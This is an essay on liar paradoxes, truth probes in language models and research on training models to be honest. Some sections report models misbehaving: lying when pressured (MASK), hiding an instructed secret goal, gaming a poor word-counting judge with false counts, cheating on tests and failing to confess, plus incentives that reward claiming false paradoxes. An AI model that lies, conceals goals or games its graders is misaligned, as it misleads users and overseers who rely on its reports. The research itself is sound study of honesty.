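Suppose we ask whether "This sentence is false" is true or false. Let p be the probability for "true" and q the probability for "false". We can then calculate the loss for each view of the liar:

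| View of the liar | p | q | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss is lowest when the verdict is definite, whether true or false. Burns and colleagues note that the confidence term amounts to the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. This assumption suits their method, which they designed for questions with well-defined answers, but many theories of the liar reject it.

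A few liar sentences among thousands of ordinary questions would barely change the direction, so a trained probe could still give the liar any pair of probabilities. But the method's final answer is the average of p and 1 − q, which is 0.5 for each of the last three rows. To distinguish a gap from a glut, we would have to look at p and q separately, much as we do with a model's answers in bilateral questioning.

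We also can't make the second copy by adding "not" to the liar sentence, because "This sentence is not false" refers to itself rather than to the original. With only two truth values, it is therefore a truth-teller. Attaching the answers to a question about the liar avoids this problem.

Even for ordinary questions, a low loss doesn't prove that the probe has found truth, because the method may pick up some other prominent difference between the two copies (*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024).

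### A sentence about the probe

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, tested a probe on sentences about its own score. Jansma used the difference-in-means method on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with 120 training sentences. The probe correctly classified 94% of 36 other sentences, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It also scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately. But its scores were scattered for sentences like this one, which we can call D:

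D: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

Jansma describes the experiment as a toy example, and the scattered scores may have little to do with paradox. Jansma built the probe after the model was trained, so the model has no information about what the probe will output. The model also lacks this information when it processes "The truth probe's score for 'Paris is in France' evaluates to TRUE", which doesn't refer to itself. If scores for sentences like that are just as scattered, self-reference isn't the cause.

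Jansma also gives an argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. If D is true, the probe scores it false, and if D is false, the probe scores it true, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma concludes that no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe and its outputs.

This argument uses the same reasoning as Tarski's undefinability theorem, with the probe in place of the formula for truth. The conclusion is correct, but it applies to any fixed method of sorting sentences into true and false, not just to directions or language models. For example, it applies to a person labeling sentences by hand who reads "You will write 'false' next to this sentence."

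### Why no paradox follows

D leads to a contradiction only if we assume that the probe is perfect. For a real probe, D has an ordinary truth value:

| The probe's verdict on D | Is D true? | Is the probe right? |
|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | No |
| True | No | No |

Let x be D's truth value and v the probe's verdict, with 1 for true and 0 for false. D's equation is x = 1 − v. The probe's weights and the model's activations determine v, so the equation always has exactly one solution. It becomes the liar's equation, x = 1 − x, only if we also assume that v = x. We can find out whether D is true by running the probe and reversing its verdict.

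If we replace the probe with truth itself, we get a sentence stating that its own truth value is "false". Weaver (2025) considers such a sentence in *Truth and meaningfulness*. If every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value, either value leads to a contradiction here. Weaver concludes that we can't make that assumption, and that reasoning about truth in general requires intuitionistic logic, which doesn't include the law of excluded middle. D doesn't threaten the assumption of definite truth values, because a probe, unlike a truth value, can be wrong about a sentence.

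We also can't infer much about a probe's average accuracy from one guaranteed error. If Jansma had added D to the 36 test sentences, the probe's score would have dropped from 94% to 92%. We can write as many sentences like D as we want by joining its claim to any true statement, as in "Snow is white, and the truth probe scores this sentence false." But they would noticeably lower a probe's accuracy only if people used them often.

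The argument leaves open whether a probe could be right about every sentence that doesn't mention the probe. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) similarly notes that Tarski's theorem doesn't rule out a truth predicate for a restricted language.

Another limit applies even to sentences that don't mention the probe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that no program can forbid exactly the false sentences of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. A model and its probe together are a program, so they can't classify all of these sentences correctly. This limit doesn't explain mistakes about simple products such as five times seven, and it is less immediate than the one from D because it concerns infinitely many sentences, nearly all of them too long for any model to read.

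The phrase "the truth probe" in D must also refer to exactly one probe. If nobody has built one, the phrase refers to nothing, and D resembles "The present king of France is bald." If there are two, the phrase is ambiguous. If we rewrite D to name one of them, say probe A, then A must be wrong about the sentence, but probe B can still be right. As in Tarski's hierarchy, the problem moves up a level. B can classify every sentence about A's outputs, but we can write a sentence about B's own output that B must get wrong.

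The ordinary liar sentence doesn't mention a probe, so this argument doesn't show that a probe must misclassify it. On Prior's view, the liar sentence is false, so a probe that classifies it as false is correct.

### Degrees of truth

Many probes give scores between 0 and 1, and the liar's equation has the solution ½ if we allow truth values in that range, so 0.5 could be the right score for the liar. Jansma shows that allowing these values doesn't solve the problem in general, using the sentence "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". That sentence is completely true if its truth value is below 0.5 and completely false otherwise, so no value is consistent.

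| Suppose its truth value is | Is that below 0.5? | Then its truth value should be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 1 | No | 0 |

No value works, because the result jumps from 1 to 0 at the point where it would need to be 0.5. A continuous rule can't jump like this. If all its results are between 0 and 1, its graph from x = 0 to x = 1 has to meet the diagonal line where the result equals x.

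We could therefore guarantee a solution by allowing only continuous rules. For example, we could change "less than 0.5" to "less than roughly 0.5", and let the result fall steadily from 1 at x = 0.49 to 0 at x = 0.51. Then x = 0.5 is a solution. But this is another case of revenge, because we would have to give up exact statements about truth values, which seem clear and which we need to explain the theory.

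A probe's score isn't a degree of truth. Jansma points out that a probe doesn't follow this theory just because its scores lie between 0 and 1. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at telling true statements from false ones.

If we treat the score as a probability, a probe can at least limit its error on a sentence about itself. Consider "The probe gives this sentence a score below 0.5", and measure the error as the squared difference between the score and the sentence's truth value. Any score s below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so the error is (1 − s)², which is more than 0.25. Any score of 0.5 or above makes it false, so the error is s², which is at least 0.25. A score of 0.5 therefore gives the smallest error. The confidence term in the loss function used by Burns and colleagues penalises that score more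 than any other consistent answer.

*Logical Induction* (2016) studies an idealised program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them day by day. The paper considers a series of sentences, one for each day, each of which is true if and only if the program gives it a probability below 50% on that day. The program would learn to raise the probabilities if they stayed clearly below 50%, because the sentences would keep being true, and to lower them if they stayed clearly above 50%, because the sentences would keep being false. So the probabilities approach 50%, although each sentence is either true or false.

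### What a third category contains

A probe could also have a third category, "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained such probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one classifier to recognise true statements, another for false ones and a third for "neither", then combined the classifiers' scores into three probabilities.

The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would be if the model represented falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. This suggests that a single scale from false to true leaves out some of what the activations contain. Two-valued probes often confidently classified the "neither" statements as true or false. The researchers also moved activations along each truth direction and measured how this changed the probability of a correct completion, compared with a random one. The effect was nearly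 three times as strong for their "true" direction as for the difference-in-means direction.

But their "neither" class consists of statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," and contains no paradoxes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as "neither" when the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. This is closest to "unknown", although some philosophers would say that a statement about a city that doesn't exist is neither true nor false. A probe trained on these examples might just detect unfamiliar names, and the liar sentence doesn't contain any.

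Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that familiarity affects how much a probe's verdicts change when its training labels change. They compared two kinds of statement that they treated as neither true nor false: statements about invented names, and statements about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home city. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled one of the two kinds as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its verdicts changed. Relabelling the statements with invented names changed up to 40% of verdicts, while relabelling the fictional ones changed at most 8.2%. The two kinds differ so much that we can't assume a probe trained on either would recognise a liar sentence, which is neither fictional nor unfamiliar.

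Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, included liar sentences when training the probe on Gemma 3 4B described earlier. But the probe only separates coherent statements from all others, so it doesn't distinguish a liar sentence from a sentence about a square circle.

A third verdict also allows a new sentence that the probe must get wrong: "The probe classifies this sentence as false or neither." The sentence is false if the verdict is "true" and true if the verdict is "false" or "neither", so the probe is wrong in all three cases. The strengthened liar raises the same problem for people who call the liar neither true nor false.

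The probe can avoid this error by giving no verdict. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method allows this because it can return several labels or none, and returning none means that a statement is too unusual for any of the three classes. The sentence above would then be false, but the probe would not have misclassified it. Returning no label would also be a sensible response to the ordinary liar sentence from a probe trained without paradoxes. There seems to be no published test of whether the probe responds this way.

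### When a probe does better than the model's answer

Burns and colleagues found that their probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Putting examples with wrong answers in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80% to 71%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined two older models and found that lying was rarely a good description of results like these, though some researchers interpreted them that way. The probes did better largely because their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The probe and the model seldom confidently contradicted each other, except on one of the three sets of questions.

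In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, although the right answer was "NO" for half of them. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

The model's output probabilities also contained most of this information. The model always gave "YES" the higher probability, but the margin was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, without using its activations.

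| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when choosing YES or NO | AUC from output probabilities | AUC from a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 4 billion | 92% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 8 billion | 94% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The probe therefore helped most with a small model that was strongly biased toward one answer, and its advantage nearly disappeared in the larger models. Villuri and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, but if the trend continues, probes would add little to the leading models' answers on questions like these.

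A probe also can't recover an answer that the model hasn't computed. In another test, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the smallest model whether the ant ended up at a certain position. The probe's AUC (0.5 for guessing) was 0.70 after two or three moves and 0.58 after four to six. Bae's truth directions did no better than guessing on circular systems. For such problems, having the model write out its reasoning may help more than a probe. On the logic questions, written reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, about the same as the probe's accuracy without written reasoning.

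A two-valued probe can only classify the liar sentence as true or false, and either result conflicts with a model's correct explanation that the sentence is paradoxical. This conflict isn't evidence that the model is lying.

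## What should an honest model say about its own statements, and can it be trained to?

A model lies when it says something it believes to be false in order to mislead. If a model thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, its reply is untruthful, but the model is being honest. If it believes the answer is Sydney but says "Canberra" to trick the user, its reply is dishonest even though it is truthful.

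*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models of the time did well on tests of truthfulness but often lied when a prompt pressured them.

### Three sentences about the speaker

Some sentences are harder to say honestly than truthfully:

| What the model says | Can it be true? | Can the model say it honestly? |
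|---|---|---|
| "I am lying" | Yes, if the model believes it is false | No |
| "This reply is false" | Only on theories like Priest's, where it is also false | Only if the model accepts such a theory |
| "My next answer will be no" | Yes, if the next answer is no | Yes, if the model expects to say no |

If lying just means saying what one believes to be false, "I am lying" amounts to "I believe that this statement is false." This is a claim about the model's beliefs, so it is true if the model believes the statement is false, and false otherwise. But to say it honestly, the model would have to believe the statement, and so believe that it considers the same statement false.

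"This reply is false" is a liar sentence if it is the whole reply. Suppose a longer reply counts as true only if every sentence in it is true. Then "This reply is false. Snow is black." is simply false, because its second sentence is false. If we change "black" to "white", the second sentence is true and the paradox returns. So a model can't remove the paradox by adding a correct explanation after the liar sentence. It can quote the sentence without creating a paradox, though, because quoting a sentence doesn't assert it.

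"My next answer will be no" is a forecast that the model can usually make true. But if the user then asks whether 2 + 2 = 4, the model has to either give a false answer or let its forecast fail. It should say yes and admit that the forecast was wrong. An honest forecast only has to match what the model expected at the time. Since models often predict their own behaviour poorly, it should also convey how unsure the model is.

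### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. By default, a model should not mislead anyone by intentionally making untrue statements or by deliberately leaving out something that would significantly change the user's understanding. It should also be open about its knowledge, confidence, abilities and actions. An innocent mistake breaks neither of the first two rules, so they concern honesty more than truthfulness.

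An explicit instruction can override these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer builds a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI accepts the reply that Fred isn't sure, although the model has just read that it does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from the facts transparent, but here it is transparent only to the developer. OpenAI also describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet.

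Two other examples involve forced choice. In one, a user asks a moral question and demands only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI wants a one-word answer and counts a long discussion as a violation. In the other, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the model says that an imaginary coin has landed on yes.

The coin flip would also suit the truth-teller. It gives the user a truth value while making clear that nothing determines which value is correct. It doesn't help with "Will you answer no to this question?", because "yes" and "no" are both untruthful answers. A request for one word isn't obviously permission to say something untrue, so "Neither" seems a better reply than "yes" or "no".

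### Four ways to answer a question about the liar

Suppose a user asks whether "This sentence is false" is true. The model could follow any of these policies:

| Policy | Example reply | Which theories support it? | How could it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a value | "It's false." | Prior's, and partly Priest's | It makes the liar sound like an ordinary falsehood |
| Refuse | "I'd rather not say." | None rules it out | It hides what the model knows |
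| Explain the structure | "If a sentence is true exactly when things are as it states, this one can't be just true or just false." | All of them | It could sound like a final answer to the philosophical question |
| Reject both | "I don't accept the sentence, and I don't accept its negation." | Gap theories such as Kripke's | It could sound like ignorance |

A model that answers "false" may be right under a theory such as Prior's. But it has to name the theory, because most people would otherwise take "false" to mean that things are not as the sentence describes them.

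A refusal asserts nothing about the sentence, so it can't be untruthful. But a user can't tell whether the model is ignorant, is following company policy or has found a paradox. If the model knows the derivation and deliberately hides it, it probably breaks OpenAI's rule about omissions.

Gap theorists would agree with rejecting both the liar sentence and its negation, but Priest and Prior would not, because they both accept the negation. There is also a problem with applying this policy to "The model does not accept this sentence", which is false if the model accepts it and true if the model doesn't. Other people can consistently accept this sentence, but the model can't truthfully do so. The model also can't report its decision by saying "I don't accept that sentence", because it would be asserting what the sentence states while denying that it accepts it.

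Explaining the structure works here too. The model can say that the sentence is true if the model doesn't accept it and false if the model does, without committing to either. This policy seems the best of the four for the liar as well, because it informs the user and doesn't depend on one theory of truth. If the user wants a verdict, the model can give one and say which theory it comes from. But when an answer exists, as when a circle of statements has only one solution, the model should give it.

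### Moore's paradox

Asserting something while denying that one believes it is a well-known problem in philosophy. G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents themselves as believing it, then takes this back in the second half of the sentence. The sentence is not odd if the speaker is only reading it aloud.

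*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand this link between assertion and belief. The study used eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on and off. Each model read a statement by a speaker called Robin and judged whether it made sense. Each statement was one of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", followed by one of three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't".

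Models generally accepted the first ending most often and the last least often, as people do. The one exception was Haiku with reasoning on. Rewording the second half of Moore's sentence usually made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar phrase.

In the next test, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This is no longer odd, because Robin hasn't asserted the first part. As a control, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet and stays odd. The table shows how much the classroom setting changed the share of models' answers that accepted each statement, in percentage points:

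| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| A worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The models mostly responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence, and not just to the classroom.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. In the speaker test, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In the listener test, it was given Robin's sentence and rated how likely each situation was. If a model interprets Robin by estimating what she would say in each situation, its answers in the two tests should match.

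In the speaker test, most models followed the rule that people assert only what they believe. For example, when Robin had good evidence that a glass skywalk was safe but couldn't believe it, these models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe.

In the listener test, the models often interpreted Moore's sentence as coming from a situation where their own speaker ratings implied Robin would not say it. With reasoning on, they did this in 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family. Listener answers matched speaker ratings in every situation for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

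Some of this mismatch may come from the scoring. The test counted a sentence as something Robin might say only if the model gave it more than a minimum probability, between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say Moore's sentence 3% of the time in one situation and never in the others. A listener who heard it should be certain that Robin is in the first situation, but the test would count this as a mismatch.

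The models' written reasoning is better evidence. When there was no context, the models used a rule, such as "sincere assertion implies belief", to reject the sentence in 70% of the reasoning traces. They did not work from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert in any trace. In the skywalk case, Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although Zheng and colleagues argue that the sentence makes sense there. They conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. This is plausible for the models they tested, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

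All of these questions were about Robin. A model could know that people should assert only what they believe and still say things it doesn't believe, as many models in *The MASK Benchmark* did. So teaching a model the rule is not enough to make it honest.

### Training models to report on their own replies

A question about a reply the model has already given is easier than "Will you answer no to this question?", because the answer can't change the earlier reply. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used such questions to train GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote two conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. The user then asks whether the previous response was true, and the assistant always tells the truth. Since half of the previous responses are correct, a model that always said it had made a mistake would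 be wrong half the time.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on a quite different task. They gave it a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they were far more expensive, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the original model never admitted the goal, while the trained model nearly always did. When the trained model had no secret goal, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals found with the share of findings that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

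Another experiment separated truthfulness from honesty. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. They trained one version to judge its replies by the facts and another to judge them by its own mistaken beliefs. The second version kept much of the improvement in honesty about secret goals, while the first kept little. If the same holds for paradoxes, training a model to repeat one theory's verdict on the liar sentence might do little for its honesty, and training it to report what it can derive seems more promising.

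The method worked much less well when the training taught the model only to admit mistakes, without also teaching it to make them. The training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. The secret goals came with an instruction to hide them, so some confessions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty. A goal that a model acquires in training might also be harder for it to describe.

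OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, it wrote a "confession" that listed the instructions it should have followed and stated whether it had followed them and what it was unsure about. A second model scored the confession only on honesty and completeness. This score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating did not lower that reward.

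In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

A model could try to deceive the judge of its confession, just as it might deceive the judge of its answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier than deception in a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. Even if a false confession also works half the time, an honest one earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.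 This should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated.

In one experiment that supports this argument, the model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of its failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

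A confession could also help when a model must answer yes or no. If asked "Will you answer no to this question?", the model could say "no" and then confess that neither answer would have been truthful. A user could write a similar question about the confession itself, but the confession doesn't have to be a yes or no.

Confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it, and OpenAI has described the method as a proof of concept. When the model failed to confess, it was usually confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that sincerely mistakes a solvable circle for a contradiction, as Bae's models often did, therefore has nothing to confess. These failures also suggest that some of the improvement from training comes from more careful checking rather than greater honesty. Barak and colleagues found that the trained model more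 often stated clearly that it had failed, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure.

Honest reporting can be unstable if the reward doesn't cover it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models to reach a target number by combining four given numbers. The models already tended to admit failed attempts, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 34% to 49% of the problems and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures.

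Tiny differences were enough to cause this. Feng and colleagues restarted the training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices that followed. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures that the final models admitted ranged from 11% to 88%.

They also trained models to use a phrase unrelated to honesty, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, some models never did and others used it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A developer who wants a model to admit its failures should therefore train it on clear rules for when to do so, and test every new version.

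A model might also learn to detect a paradox without telling the user, or say "paradox" without explaining why. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found similar problems in how models explain their answers. Learning from examples taught models to detect what had influenced their answers, but not to mention it. Reinforcement learning made them mention it more, but also shortened their explanations, which avoided inaccurate statements at the risk of leaving out useful context.

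All these methods compare a model's report with something else, such as its earlier answer or the instructions it received. Reports of inner experience are harder to check because we have no independent record of a model's experience to compare them with. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focus. They call this "self-referential processing", but it doesn't involve sentences about their own truth. Afterwards, five of seven models reported subjective experience in every trial, and the other two did in 66% and 96% of trials. Without such a prompt, only Claude 4 Opus reported any, so the reports clearly depend on the prompt.

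### What a reward would teach about paradoxes

We can work out how different rewards should affect a model's answers to paradoxes. The following argument is reasoning, not an experimental result.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a true yes-or-no answer and 0 for anything else. When it is asked "Will you answer yes to this question?", yes and no both get 1 and an explanation gets 0, so the model learns not to explain but learns no preference between yes and no. When it is asked "Will you answer no to this question?", every reply gets 0, so the reward favours none of them. Different training runs could therefore produce different habits on this second question, as they did with admissions of failure.

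An obvious solution is to give the model 1 for saying "paradox" when a problem has no consistent answer. But this can make the model say it too often. Let p be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is paradoxical. Let c be its chance of finding the right answer if the problem is solvable. On average, saying "paradox" earns p and trying to answer earns (1 − p)c. So "paradox" earns more when:

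p > c / (1 + c)

| Chance of solving a solvable problem (c) | "Paradox" earns more when p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 32% | 24% |
| 10% | 9% |

The third row uses roughly the accuracy that Bae's four models had on solvable circles. A model with that accuracy would get more reward on average by saying "paradox" even if it assigned a 70% probability to the problem being solvable. The worse a model is at solving circles, the more this reward encourages it to report paradoxes that don't exist.

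A 1-point penalty for wrongly answering "paradox" would help, raising the threshold in the third row from 24% to 57%. But the model might then guess "true" or "false" when it doesn't know. Partial credit for admitting that it hasn't solved the problem would work better. If this admission always earns 0.5 points, a model with a 30% chance of being right about "paradox" and a 22% chance of being right about a truth value does best by making it. The credit shouldn't be much higher, or the model will give up on problems it could probably solve.

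The choice of training problems matters as well. We need at least four kinds of problem, because leaving out any one of them would let a bad shortcut go unnoticed:

| Shortcut | Liar | Truth-teller | Solvable circle | Harmless self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never say "paradox" | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Stop at the first truth value that fits | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Say "paradox" if following the references gives no value, unless a sentence calls itself true | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
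| Never call a sentence that mentions itself simply true or false | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

In the solvable circles here, as in Bae's example, no statement mentions itself directly. Each shortcut fails on only one kind of problem. For example, someone using the second shortcut would call the truth-teller true without checking whether it could also be false. Many of the models that answered yes in Opper's poll also checked only one answer.

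"It is raining, and this sentence is false" is a useful training item because a model can't work out the answer from the wording alone. Training can also include questions like "Will you answer no to this question?", as long as the correct reply is that neither yes nor no would be truthful. Unlike a yes or no, that reply stays correct after the model learns it.

A program can label most of these problems correctly by counting the consistent assignments of truth values. Developers can therefore train a model to recognise these differences without deciding whether Kripke, Priest or Prior is right about the liar.
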